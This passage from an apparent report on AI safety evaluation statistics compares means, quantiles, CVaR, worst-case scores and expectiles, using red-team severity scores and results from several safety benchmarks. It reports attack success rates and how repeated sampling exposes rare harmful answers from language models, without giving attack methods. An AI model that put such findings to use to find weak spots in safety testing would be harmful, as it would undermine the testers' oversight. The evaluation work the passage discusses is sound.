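When all the scores are fairly high and close together, the arithmetic and geometric means rarely disagree. If the scores have mean $\bar x$ and variance $s^2$, then approximately

$$\text{GM} \approx \bar x - \frac{s^2}{2\bar x}.$$

If two models both have a mean accuracy of 90 percent, with standard deviations of 8 and 12 points across tasks, their geometric means differ by less than half a point. A model that led by more than this difference in arithmetic mean would still lead in geometric mean.

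Shavrina and Malykh reported much larger effects on the leaderboards of May 2021. On GLUE, a set of English language tasks, the human result rose from 16th place to first under both the geometric and the harmonic mean. On SuperGLUE, the harder successor to GLUE, it rose from third to first. The rankings on XTREME and XGLUE, two multilingual benchmarks, did not change.

The leader on SuperGLUE changed because of the two extra tasks, though, not the kind of mean. The published arithmetic means cover eight tasks, whereas the geometric and harmonic means cover ten. Over the same ten tasks, the arithmetic mean also puts humans first, with 89.4 against 88.3 for the best model, DeBERTa. Over the original eight, the geometric mean puts DeBERTa ahead by 89.9 to 89.1. GLUE may have the same problem. Over the eight GLUE columns that the paper prints, DeBERTa's geometric mean is about 90 and the human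 one about 85, so the human lead must come from results outside the table.

Computer speeds vary more than accuracies, so the choice of mean can affect rankings more. In data on over 9,000 machines, Nematallah found a strong correlation between the arithmetic and harmonic means. But in one pair of machines, the first had a slightly higher arithmetic mean, while the second had a 19 percent higher harmonic mean. A buyer who used the wrong mean could have picked the less suitable machine.

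Even when data vary widely, rankings can stay almost the same under different summary statistics. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) measured the energy that 86 downloadable language models used on seven benchmarks. They averaged accuracy with an arithmetic mean but energy with a geometric mean, because a coding benchmark would otherwise have supplied over a quarter of the total energy and an instruction-following benchmark only 3 to 5 percent. The Spearman's rank correlation between rankings by total energy and by geometric mean was between 0.985 and 0.995, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. This is likely because models that use a lot of energy on one benchmark tend to use a lot on the others.

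Agarwal and colleagues found that the ranking of algorithms on the 55 Atari games depended on the summary statistic, such as the median or the interquartile mean. However, many of the confidence intervals overlapped, so some of the differences in ranking may be due to chance.

The choice mattered more in a study of embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers that programs can search and compare. *FLARE* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ranked eight of these models without labelled data by measuring how well each model's output predicts the output of the other seven, so each model had seven scores to combine. The study also had an outside check that most comparisons of summaries lack, in the form of labelled tests on 11 data sets. The average rank correlation with those tests was 0.70 for the median, 0.56 for a trimmed mean and 0.52 for the ordinary mean.

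Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to a few pairs of models with very different internal designs, whose extreme scores are weak evidence of quality. If so, the outliers were noise, and it was right to use the median to exclude them. But on a set of philosophical texts, the mean did better, reaching 0.62 against the median's 0.43. The researchers also chose the median using the same 11 data sets on which they report its success, which probably makes it look better than it is. And with ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which compares the scores themselves instead of their order, the three summaries performed almost equally, at 0.56 for the median, 0.54 for the mean and 0.53 for the trimmed mean.

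## Quantiles, tail averages and worst cases

An evaluator who worries about family E needs a summary of the highest severity scores. The usual candidates are a high quantile, the average over a worst fraction of scores, and the maximum. This assumes that higher scores are worse. If higher scores mean safer, the evaluator has to reverse the scale or look at the low end instead.

### Definitions and the running example

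Financial firms call the *quantile* value at risk. If $F(x)$ is the share of scores at or below $x$, the quantile at level $\alpha$ is

$$Q(\alpha) = \min\{x : F(x) \ge \alpha\}.$$

For the red-team scores, the 0.9 quantile is 4, as before. Some programs interpolate between neighbouring scores instead. For example, the default rule in the Python library NumPy gives 4.4.

*CVaR*, short for conditional value at risk and also known as expected shortfall, is the average score over the worst fraction $1-\alpha$:

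$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 Q(u)\,du = Q(\alpha) + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(x_i - Q(\alpha),\, 0\big).$$

The worst tenth of the red-team scores consists of the 8 and the 10, so CVaR is 9. The right-hand formula gives the same answer. The two scores exceed the quantile, 4, by 4 and 6, a total of 10, which averages 0.5 over all 20 answers. Dividing by 0.1 gives 5, and adding the quantile gives 9. The formula also works when the worst fraction is not a whole number of scores. The worst eighth of 20 scores is 2.5 scores, so CVaR is the average of the 10, the 8 and the 4, with the 4 given half weight, which is 8.

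A common shortcut is to average every score at or above the quantile. On the red-team data, this counts the 4 in full and gives 7.3 instead of 9. The difference is negligible with many finely graded scores but can be large when many scores are tied. Suppose 2 percent of answers fail a pass-or-fail test. The 0.9 quantile is then 0 and every score is at or above it, so the shortcut gives the overall failure rate of 0.02, while the average over the worst tenth is 0.2.

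The *maximum* is the highest score, here 10. CVaR covers the ground between the mean and the maximum as the worst fraction shrinks:

| Worst fraction | Quantile where it begins | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 1 | 3.5 |
| Quarter | 2 | 5.4 |
| Tenth | 4 | 9 |
| Twentieth | 8 | 10 |

These figures weight every answer equally. If families are weighted equally instead, the 0.9 quantile is 8 and CVaR over the worst tenth is 10, because the worst answer then has a tenth of the total weight. The maximum is the same under any weighting, as long as every answer has some weight.

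### How bad the tail is

The quantile shows where the tail begins, but not how severe the answers in it are. The table illustrates this with a few of the red-team scores changed.

| Summary | Original scores | Family E scores 5 and 5 | The 4 in family D becomes 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 quantile | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| CVaR, worst tenth | 9 | 5 | 10 |
| Maximum | 10 | 5 | 10 |

If family E's answers were only moderately harmful, the quantile would still be 4, while CVaR would fall from 9 to 5. In the last column, a third severe answer raises the share of severe answers above a tenth, so the quantile doubles. CVaR rises by only one point because the answers in its tail were already severe.

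A quantile therefore suits a rule about frequency, such as a requirement that no more than one answer in ten may score above 4. It also needs less from the severity scale. If a policymaker stretches the scale without changing the order of the answers, the model with the higher quantile still has the higher quantile. CVaR is an average, so like the mean it assumes that a step from 8 to 9 is as bad as a step from 3 to 4. (A later section compares the two on coherence and elicitability, the properties by which statisticians usually judge risk measures.)

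Neither a quantile nor a tail average (CVaR) adds much to a pass-or-fail test. If a share $p$ of the answers fail, and a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0, the quantile is either 0 or 1. CVaR over the worst $1-\alpha$ of answers is $p/(1-\alpha)$, capped at 1. Over the worst tenth, a failure rate of 2 percent becomes 0.2, while failure rates of 10 and 40 percent both become 1. The failure rate itself is easier to understand and distinguishes a model that fails 10 percent of the time from one that fails 40 percent.

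### Why the maximum grows with the number of attempts

The maximum of a test can only stay the same or rise as the evaluator collects more answers. If a model gives a severe answer with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one severe answer in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. For whole-number scores starting at 0, adding up such chances for every possible score gives the expected maximum:

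$$\mathbb{E}[\max] = \sum_{k \ge 1}\big(1 - F(k-1)^n\big).$$

Suppose a model's answers have exactly the distribution of the 20 red-team scores, and the evaluator draws independently from it.

| Attempts | Expected maximum | Chance of at least one score of 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 10% |
| 5 | 5.2 | 41% |
| 20 | 8.7 | 88% |
| 100 | 10.0 | over 99% |

Every row describes the same model. A developer who ran five attempts would publish a much lower maximum than a government institute that ran a hundred, so the more careful tester would make the model look worse. CVaR over the worst tenth estimates the same quantity in both tests, although the estimate from five attempts would be very rough.

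Matching the number of prompts doesn't fully solve this problem when the data are clustered. Another hundred rewordings of family A's request would probably add only zeros and ones, while one new request might turn up another family E. Maxima are comparable only if the tests have similar numbers of both families and answers. To describe a persistent attacker, an evaluator can instead fix a number of attempts, say 20, and report the expected maximum over those attempts.

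Testing one answer per prompt can miss harmful answers that a model gives only rarely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five openly available, safety-trained models. When each model gave one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0 percent of the requests and Qwen to 63.9 percent. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent. Which model looks safer can also depend on the number of answers sampled. Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen at first, but to more after 1,000 answers per request.

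The grader's mistakes accumulate in the same way. In Angell and colleagues' test, a language model decided which answers were harmful. If such a grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63 percent of the prompts, even if the model being tested never gave a harmful one. The researchers go on to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each prompt, which is a better target because the same grader would raise it by only 0.0001.

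### Severe prompts and unlucky answers

Evaluators who report a tail average usually state the fraction, such as the worst 5 percent, but less often state what it is a fraction of. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, distinguishes a fraction of prompts from a fraction of individual answers. In the first case, the evaluator takes the prompts with the highest expected severity, averaging over the randomness in the model's answers. In the second, the evaluator takes the most severe answers, some of which are bad luck on prompts that the model usually handles well.

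These tails can differ even with only two prompts. Suppose half of the users send prompt P and half send prompt Q. Model X's answers to P always have severity 5. Its answers to Q are harmless (severity 0) nine times in ten and have severity 10 once in ten, so their expected severity is 1. Model Y's answers always have severity 6 on P and 0 on Q.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean severity | 3 | 3 |
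| Worst 5% of traffic, ordered by expected severity of the prompt | 5 | 6 |
| Worst 5% of single answers | 10 | 6 |

Model Y looks worse by the prompt tail, and model X looks worse by the answer tail. Model X's prompt tail consists of answers to P, while its answer tail consists entirely of unlucky answers to Q.

For the same fraction, the answer tail is always at least as severe as the prompt tail. The answers to the worst 5 percent of prompts make up 5 percent of all answers, and no group of that size can have a higher average severity than the most severe 5 percent. The two tail averages are equal if all answers to the same prompt get the same score.

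The prompt tail suits a developer who wants to find the subjects on which a model is reliably bad, because further training can target them. The answer tail describes the worst incidents users will meet if each asks once. An attacker who can retry is a different case, because 20 attempts at Q against model X would have an 88 percent chance of producing at least one answer with a severity of 10, even though Q looks like the safer prompt on average.

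With only one answer per prompt, an evaluator can estimate the answer tail but not the prompt tail. In the red-team data, for example, the answer that scored 10 in family E might be usual or rare for that wording, and the 8 in the same family is only limited evidence that the model is weak on the request as a whole.

Collecting a few answers per prompt makes the estimated failure rate for the worst prompts more accurate than collecting one, but the estimate is still too high. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of failing on every prompt, so the true average failure rate in the worst tenth of prompts is 0.10. With one answer per prompt, the worst tenth of the results are all failures, and their average is 1. With five answers per prompt, the tenth of prompts with the most failures has an average observed failure rate of about 0.38. The estimate is too high because the evaluator selects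 prompts that failed more often by chance, then uses the same answers to estimate their failure rate.

Reynolds describes a remedy that splits the answers, using one half to choose the worst prompts and the other half to measure them. In the example this gives 0.10 on average, whichever prompts are chosen. When prompts really differ, using the first half will sometimes select the wrong ones, so the expected result is a little below the true average for the worst prompts. In a simulation where that true average was 0.80, a version of the method that also swapped the halves and combined the results gave 0.79.

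Comparing two versions of a model, or two conditions of a test, also produces a distribution of score changes. An evaluator can subtract each prompt's old score from its new one and average the worst tenth of the differences. This shows where the model got worse, but it misses serious failures that were equally bad before and after, because their difference is zero. In the same simulation, the worst prompts were equally bad in both conditions, and the estimated average change in the worst tenth was 0.001.

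The average change can also hide much larger changes on individual questions. Reynolds cites data from a test that compared models' scores before and after adding irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons, the median net change was less than one percentage point, but scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven points on average. The comparisons share questions and related models, so they are far from independent.

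### SHARP

The clearest use of CVaR in AI evaluation is a test of social harm by Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*. They gave 11 models the same 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects, drawn from an earlier test suite called BEATS and related benchmarks. Three language models graded every answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. The grades on these four dimensions become numbers $h_i$ between 0 and 1, and the answer's *log-risk* combines them:

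$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{4}\ln(1-h_i),$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents the logarithm of zero. An answer with 0.5 on all four dimensions has a log-risk of 2.8, and one with 0.9 on a single dimension and 0 on the others has 2.3. The main statistic is the CVaR of log-risk over the worst 5 percent, which is about 46 of the 901 answers. The last column of the table applies CVaR to a second score, the combined harm $1-\prod(1-h_i)$, which cannot exceed 1.

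| Model | Mean log-risk | CVaR of log-risk | CVaR of combined harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 | 0.772 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 | 0.962 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 | 0.965 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.868 | 0.971 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.589 | 3.895 | 0.967 |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.519 | 0.984 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.209 | 5.286 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.296 | 5.735 | 0.994 |
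| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 5.988 | 0.995 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.968 | 7.934 | 0.998 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 | 0.998 |

The table gives little support to the argument by Abhishek and colleagues that averages conceal the worst behaviour and that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. The mean and the CVaR of log-risk put 54 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. The exception is Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose means differ by 3 percent and tails by 8 percent. That reversal may be due to chance, since a fifth of all pairs were too close to separate by CVaR, most of them neighbours in the ranking. The ratio of the worst model to the best is also larger for the mean (almost 14) than for the tail (five).

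The researchers suggest excluding every model whose CVaR exceeds a chosen limit. With these results, a limit on the mean could admit the same models as any CVaR limit outside the range 3.50 to 3.78. CVaR limits within that range admit Gemini 1.5 Pro but not Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and no limit on the mean would admit the same set.

Other choices affect the ranking more. When the researchers left out either the Claude grader or the Gemini grader, the rank correlation with the original CVaR order fell to 0.891, meaning that three pairs of models changed places. Both graders were also among the models tested. The choice of scale also affects the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a slightly better tail than Qwen3 on log-risk and a slightly worse one on combined harm. The two scales put any two answers in the same order, so a quantile would have ranked the models identically on either, but they space the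 answers differently, which changes an average. The paper describes both as ordinal risk scores, and an ordinal score is a weak basis for any average, including CVaR.

Log-risk does have a practical advantage. On the combined-harm scale, 10 of the 11 models have a CVaR between 0.96 and 1, so that scale barely distinguishes them.

Each model in *SHARP* answered each prompt only once, so the paper's tail measures the worst 5 percent of single answers, although the paper describes it as the worst 5 percent of prompts. Differences between models explain 14 percent of the variance in log-risk, and differences between prompts explain 26 percent. The remaining 60 percent combines chance with weaknesses specific to individual models, and separating them would require a second answer from each model to each prompt.

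### Worst cases in the EU Code of Practice dashboard

"Worst case" can also mean the worst of several versions of the same question. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues use it this way in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026). Their public website rates 18 models on the four systemic risks in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The test has 1,188 items from 19 existing benchmarks. It presents each item to each model in four altered forms, such as a paraphrase or a follow-up asking whether it is sure, and once inside a simulated workplace scenario. The original wording does not count towards the rating because it may have been in the model's training data.

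Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher means safer. Visitors can switch between an average and a worst-case summary. The average gives half the weight to the four altered forms and half to the scenario. The worst-case summary takes the lowest score for each item and averages these over the items. Every item still counts equally, including those that the model handles safely in every form, so this is neither a maximum over the whole test nor a CVaR. On the red-team data, the same procedure would average the highest severity in each family (1, 2, 3, 4 and 10) to get 4.

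Every model loses between 15 and 37 points in the switch from the average to the worst case. Most of the ranking survives. Claude Haiku 4.5 stays first and Mistral Small 4 last, and only five of the 153 pairs of models change order. The largest move is that of Llama 3.1 8B, which drops from 11th place to 13th:

| Model | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.4 | 35.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 |
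| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 72.3 | 49.3 |

These three models have almost identical averages, but Llama's worst-case score is about 14 points lower than those of the other two. *SHARP* was designed to find this kind of hidden difference. Part of the gap comes from the weights. Gemma and Qwen do worse in the scenario than on the altered forms, and the scenario counts for half of the average but is only one of the five scores that can set the minimum. The rest of the gap is probably because Llama's failures are spread over more of the items.

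The size of the drop is harder to interpret, because the lowest of five scores falls below the average even if no version is harder than another. Suppose a model answers safely 90 percent of the time, independently, whatever the wording. The chance that all five answers to an item are safe is $0.9^5$, or 59 percent, so the worst-case score would be 31 points below the average by chance alone. Emmerson and colleagues record one score per version, so there is no way to tell a model that is sensitive to wording from one whose answers vary even when the wording stays the same. The comparison between models is still fairer than a comparison of maxima from tests of different sizes, because every item has the same number of versions.

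Minima are also more sensitive to faults in the test. A human rater compared 96 altered items with the originals and found that 83 percent still tested the same harm, but only 67 percent did for manipulation. If an altered item gets a low score only because it no longer matches the grading rule, that score becomes the item's worst case, while an average would dilute it.

### The worst few results

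A simpler check is to average the worst few results, for example the worst one, three and five. *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark of truthfulness, safety and efficiency, reports these figures alongside percentiles in an appendix. For safety, the listed differences are −2.9 for the mean and −2.1 for the median, but −6.5 for the worst five, −8.2 for the worst three and −11.3 for the worst one. Truthfulness and efficiency show the same pattern. It is strongest for efficiency, where the difference is −4.5 for the mean and −18.7 for the worst one.

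Like the maximum, an average over a fixed number of the worst results tends to become more extreme as the sample grows. The worst five of the 20 red-team scores are the worst 25%, while the worst five of 2,000 would be the worst 0.25%. CVaR avoids this by fixing the fraction of results it averages.

The main results in Chen and colleagues show how looking at the worst category can reverse a comparison. Their safety score is the share of attacks that succeed, so lower is better. Overall, attacks succeed 68 percent of the time against DPSK-Qwen-14B and 70 percent of the time against GLM-4-Z1-32B. Among the categories reported separately (economic crime, violence, copyright violations and self-harm), the highest success rate is 97 percent for DPSK and 74 percent for GLM. DPSK therefore looks slightly safer overall but much worse in its weakest category. However, DPSK's highest rate is for copyright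 violations, while GLM's is for self-harm, where DPSK's rate is 59 percent. Someone who considers help with self-harm far more serious than help with piracy would still prefer DPSK on these figures.

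## Expectiles

CVaR over the worst tenth of the red-team scores depends only on the 8 and the 10, so it doesn't change when the other 18 answers improve. The mean counts every answer but gives a 10 no more weight than a 0. An *expectile* is a compromise between the two, a weighted average of all the scores that gives more weight to those above the expectile than to those below it.

### From the mean to the expectile

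The mean is the value $m$ that minimizes the sum of squared distances to the scores, $\sum_i (x_i-m)^2$. The distances from the mean to the scores above it add up to the same total as the distances to the scores below it. Four of the red-team scores exceed the mean of 2, by 1, 2, 6 and 8 points, for a total of 17. The five zeros and seven ones fall below it by a total of 17 points as well.

Powell and Newey (1987), in *Asymmetric Least Squares Estimation and Testing*, gave the two sides different weights. The expectile at level $t$, a number between 0 and 1, is the value of $m$ that minimises

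$$t\sum_{x_i>m}(x_i-m)^2+(1-t)\sum_{x_i\le m}(m-x_i)^2 .$$

At $t=0.5$ this gives the mean, and at higher levels the expectile moves up towards the maximum. The derivative with respect to $m$ is

$$-2t\sum_{x_i>m}(x_i-m)+2(1-t)\sum_{x_i\le m}(m-x_i),$$

and it is zero at the expectile $e_t$, where

$$t\sum_{x_i>e_t}(x_i-e_t)=(1-t)\sum_{x_i\le e_t}(e_t-x_i).$$

The sum on the left is the total excess above the expectile, and the sum on the right is the total shortfall below it. At level 0.9, the shortfall is therefore nine times the excess. Only one value of $m$ satisfies the equation, because raising $m$ reduces the excess and increases the shortfall.

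Applying the same weights to absolute distances instead of squared ones gives the quantile. Powell and Newey wanted a regression method with properties like those of quantile regression but much simpler to calculate. Most later papers credit them with the expectile, although its origin is disputed. According to *Greetings to everyone at SOBIE 2025*, a web page that collects research on expectiles, two papers can share some of the credit.

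### Computing the 0.9 expectile

The balance equation can be rearranged into a weighted average,

$$e_t=\frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\begin{cases}t & \text{if } x_i>e_t\\ 1-t & \text{if } x_i\le e_t,\end{cases}$$

a form that also appears in Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2015), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*. The weights depend on the expectile, which is still unknown, so the evaluator starts from a guess and repeats the calculation. The mean is a convenient first guess.

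| Current value | Scores above it | New weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 3, 4, 8, 10 | (0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 15) / (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 16) = 4.615 |
| 4.615 | 8, 10 | (0.9 × 18 + 0.1 × 22) / (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 18) = 5.111 |
| 5.111 | 8, 10 | 5.111 |

The calculation stops at 5.111 because the same two scores are still above it. They exceed it by 2.89 and 4.89 points, a total of 7.78. The other 18 scores fall short of it by a total of 70, nine times as much.

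Computing an expectile doesn't take much longer on larger data sets. Schnabel and Eilers (2009), in *Optimal expectile smoothing*, report that weighted regression minimizes the expectile loss in a handful of iterations. The Python library SciPy has an expectile function that accepts a separate weight for each score.

Cluster weighting is straightforward with expectiles because we can multiply each score's weight of 0.9 or 0.1 by its weight from the choice of population. If the five families count equally, the 8 and the 10 each have a tenth of the total population weight, and the 0.9 expectile rises from 5.11 to 6.73.

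### Equal levels, unequal strictness

At level 0.9, the red-team scores have a quantile of 4, an expectile of 5.11 and a CVaR of 9. The level is a share of the scores for a quantile or a CVaR, but for an expectile it is a share of the scores' total distance from the expectile. Scores above 5.11 account for a tenth of that distance, 7.78 points out of 77.78.

The expectile doesn't always lie between the other two, as the changes to the data from the previous section show.

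| Summary | Original scores | Family E scores 5 and 5 | The 4 in family D becomes 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 quantile | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.9 expectile | 5.11 | 3.27 | 6.14 |
| CVaR, worst tenth | 9 | 5 | 10 |

The expectile falls below the quantile when family E becomes only moderately harmful, and also under cluster weighting, where the quantile is 8. In the last column, the expectile rises by only about a point, while the quantile doubles. *An Efficient Hybrid Approach of Quantile and Expectile Regression* (2025) lists this smoothness as an advantage over quantiles, along with faster computation and better use of the data.

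For many common distributions, an expectile is much less strict than the quantile at the same level. *Assessing Value at Risk with CARE, the Conditional AutoRegressive Expectile Models*, by Kuan, Yeh and Hsu, calculates how much of a distribution lies beyond its expectile. The paper studies financial returns, where low values are bad, so its level of 0.1 corresponds to 0.9 on a severity scale. The t distribution in the last row resembles the normal distribution but produces extreme values more often.

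| Distribution | Share beyond the 0.9 expectile | Share beyond the 0.99 expectile |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 25.0% | 9.2% |
| Normal | 19.5% | 4.3% |
| t with 3 degrees of freedom | 14.5% | 2.4% |

An expectile therefore corresponds to a stricter quantile when the tail is heavier. Kuan and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a risk manager rarely knows the shape of the tail in advance. They simulated samples of 1,000 returns in which about one in a hundred came from a distribution of catastrophic losses. Making those losses larger changed the expectile but not the 5 percent quantile.

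CVaR is always at least as strict as the expectile at the same level, a relationship studied in *Relative Bound and Asymptotic Comparison of Expectile with Respect to Expected Shortfall* (2019). *A Remark on the Structure of Expectiles* (Delbaen, 2013) implies a slightly tighter limit. On a severity scale, the expectile at level $t$ cannot exceed the average of the worst fraction $(1-t)/t$ of the scores. For the 0.9 expectile, this is the worst ninth, which averages 8.5 in the red-team data. The level would have to rise to about 0.993 for the expectile to reach the CVaR of 9.

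### What the number means

*Interpreting Expectiles* (Philipps, 2022) describes an expectile as the value that would be the mean if values above it were more likely than they are. At level 0.9, they would have to be nine times as likely relative to the values below. If the red-team table contained nine copies each of the 8 and the 10 and one copy of every other score, the ordinary mean of its 36 rows would be 5.11.

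The expectile is also a weighted average of two group averages. The severe answers average 9 and the other 18 average 1.22. After reweighting, each group has half the total weight, so the expectile is halfway between them. The groups have equal weight only because a tenth of the scores lie above the expectile. With more severe answers, the severe group would get more than half the weight.

An evaluator could explain the quantile by saying that nine answers in ten score 4 or less, and CVaR by saying that the worst tenth average 9. The expectile has no equally short explanation. It is neither the share of answers above a threshold nor the average of an easily identifiable group, and which scores get extra weight depends on the expectile itself. Emmer and colleagues also call it less intuitive than the other two.

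A change in the expectile is also harder to interpret, because every score contributes to it. If the 18 milder answers all became completely harmless, the 0.9 expectile would fall from 5.11 to 4.5, while CVaR would stay at 9. Less severe answers in family E could cause the same fall. An expectile is therefore better understood as a mean tilted towards severe answers than as a measure of the tail. An evaluator may want that in a single overall score, but it is a drawback when the aim is to measure how bad the worst answers are.

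Like the mean and CVaR, the expectile assumes that equal steps on the severity scale are equally important. It adds nothing to a pass-or-fail test. If a share $p$ of the answers fail, and a failure counts as 1, the balance equation gives

$$e_t=\frac{tp}{tp+(1-t)(1-p)}.$$

At level 0.9, failure rates of 2, 10 and 40 percent give expectiles of 0.16, 0.5 and 0.86. Unlike CVaR, the expectile always changes when the failure rate does, but the failure rate itself is easier to read.

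### Choosing the level

The most direct way to choose a level is to decide how many points of shortfall, $r$, should balance one point of excess. The level is then $t=r/(1+r)$.

| Points of shortfall per point of excess | Level | Expectile, question-weighted | Expectile, cluster-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 5.1 | 6.7 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 6.5 | 7.7 |
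| 99 | 0.99 | 8.6 | 9.4 |

Kuan and colleagues illustrate the ratio with an example from finance, the margin, which is the deposit a trader must make to cover possible losses. A deposit that is too small leaves some losses uncovered, and one that is too large ties up money. The level sets the share of the total expected cost that comes from uncovered losses.

Bellini (2019), in *Financial applications of expectiles*, uses the ratio as a rule for accepting investments. An investment passes if its expected gains are at least a stated multiple of its expected losses. An evaluator could use a similar rule for a severity limit. Suppose a policymaker sets the limit at 5 and the minimum ratio at 9, and the red-team scores exceed 5 by a total of 8 points and fall short of it by a total of 68. The ratio is 68/8 = 8.5, so the model narrowly fails. The rule is equivalent to requiring a 0.9 expectile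 of at most 5, but the policymaker can check it without calculating an expectile.

In a safety test, it is less clear why a shortfall matters, since nobody is harmed when an answer is milder than the reported number. The developer might use the number to decide how much to spend on safeguards. Preparing for a severity of 5 would then waste money on harmless answers and leave too little protection against a 10. The 0.9 expectile minimises the total loss if being underprepared is nine times as bad as being overprepared by the same amount, and if both losses grow with the square of the gap between the reported number and the actual severity. If the losses grow in proportion to the gap, the 0.9 quantile minimises the total instead. An evaluator who can't justify squared losses has little reason to prefer the expectile on these grounds.

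Which model looks safer can depend on the level. In the earlier example with two prompts, models X and Y both had a mean severity of 3. Half of X's answers scored 5, 45 percent scored 0 and 5 percent scored 10. Half of Y's answers scored 6 and half scored 0. At level 0.9, the expectiles are 5.0 for X and 5.4 for Y, so Y looks worse. At level 0.99, they are 8.8 for X and 5.9 for Y, so X looks worse. The order changes at a ratio of 12.5, or a level of about 0.93, and few policymakers could say with confidence whether their own ratio is 9 or 15.

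Another approach is to choose the level at which the expectile equals a familiar quantile. In the red-team data, the expectile at level 0.83 equals the 0.9 quantile, which is 4. The evaluator should choose the level once, on a reference model, and use it for every model. If the level were matched separately for each model, each expectile would equal that model's quantile and add no new information.

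### Use in finance and reinforcement learning

Most applications of expectiles as risk measures are in finance. Kuan and colleagues used them to assess the risk of stock market indices, and *Expectile Risk Quadrangle and Applications* (Kuzmenko, Malandii and Uryasev, 2023) lists several studies that use them to choose investment portfolios. Expectiles are attractive partly because they have a combination of mathematical properties that neither the quantile nor CVaR has, as explained in the next section.

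Researchers disagree about whether this is enough reason to switch. Bellini and Di Bernardino (2017) conclude from theory and from forecasts on real data that expectiles are perfectly reasonable alternatives to both older measures. Emmer and colleagues find too little evidence to replace CVaR with expectiles in every use, and consider CVaR the best of the measures for practical use. They also note that the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, recommended replacing the quantile with CVaR in banks' internal models of market risk. These positions are compatible, since expectiles can be a reasonable alternative without being the best choice.

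Reinforcement learning often uses expectiles as a computational tool. A program that learns from recorded data may need to estimate the value of the best available action, even though the records don't include every action. Implicit Q-learning (Kostrikov et al., 2021) approximates that value with a high expectile. The expectile doesn't measure risk here, because the aim is still to maximise the average reward.

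Patel, Gupte and colleagues (2026) do use the expectile to measure risk in *Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective*. Their algorithm adjusts a program's behaviour to reduce an expectile of its total cost. They first tested it on a small problem with a known solution, in which the program repeatedly chooses between two actions. One has an average cost of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other has an average cost of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. With two choices left, taking the more variable action twice is best at expectile levels up to 0.76, and taking the steadier one twice is best from 0.77. The algorithm found the best sequence at every level they considered.

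They then trained programs to control three simulated machines: a robot arm (Reacher), a hopping leg (Hopper) and a cart that balances a pole (InvertedPendulum). The table gives the average and standard deviation of the reward across test episodes.

| Training objective | Reacher | Hopper | InvertedPendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −28.5 ± 3.6 | 340 ± 130 | 997.9 ± 39.0 |
| Mean and variance | −20.8 ± 2.8 | 431 ± 137 | 998.3 ± 24.7 |
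| CVaR, level 0.8 | −23.5 ± 2.9 | 330 ± 12 | 996.8 ± 41.2 |
| CVaR, level 0.9 | −28.1 ± 3.7 | 350 ± 167 | 965.0 ± 147.9 |
| Expectile, level 0.65 | −18.3 ± 2.9 | 1,000 ± 264 | 947.0 ± 131.9 |
| Expectile, level 0.8 | −19.0 ± 2.8 | 909 ± 213 | 999.0 ± 21.6 |
| Expectile, level 0.9 | −20.5 ± 2.8 | 1,055 ± 656 | 999.6 ± 11.3 |

The results only partly support Patel and colleagues' claim that the expectile gives better average rewards and lower variance than all the alternatives. The claim holds for the pendulum at levels 0.8 and 0.9. On Reacher, the rewards are higher but vary about as much as those from the mean-and-variance objective. On Hopper, the average reward more than doubles, but the standard deviation at level 0.9 is the largest of any method. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of the task and argue that comparing variances means little when the standard method never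 learned to hop properly.

It is also odd that training on an expectile produced a higher average reward than training on the average itself, since this could not have happened if both runs had found the best possible behaviour. Patel and colleagues suspect that the expectile made learning easier, but they offer no theoretical explanation. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for using the expectile to summarise test scores.

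A limited search found no AI safety evaluation that reports an expectile, although one may exist. Part of the reason could be that expectiles are unfamiliar. In *Expectile regression*, Cho writes that, despite being a professor of machine learning, he had never heard of the concept until he studied the paper on implicit Q-learning.

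## Comparing the summaries as risk measures

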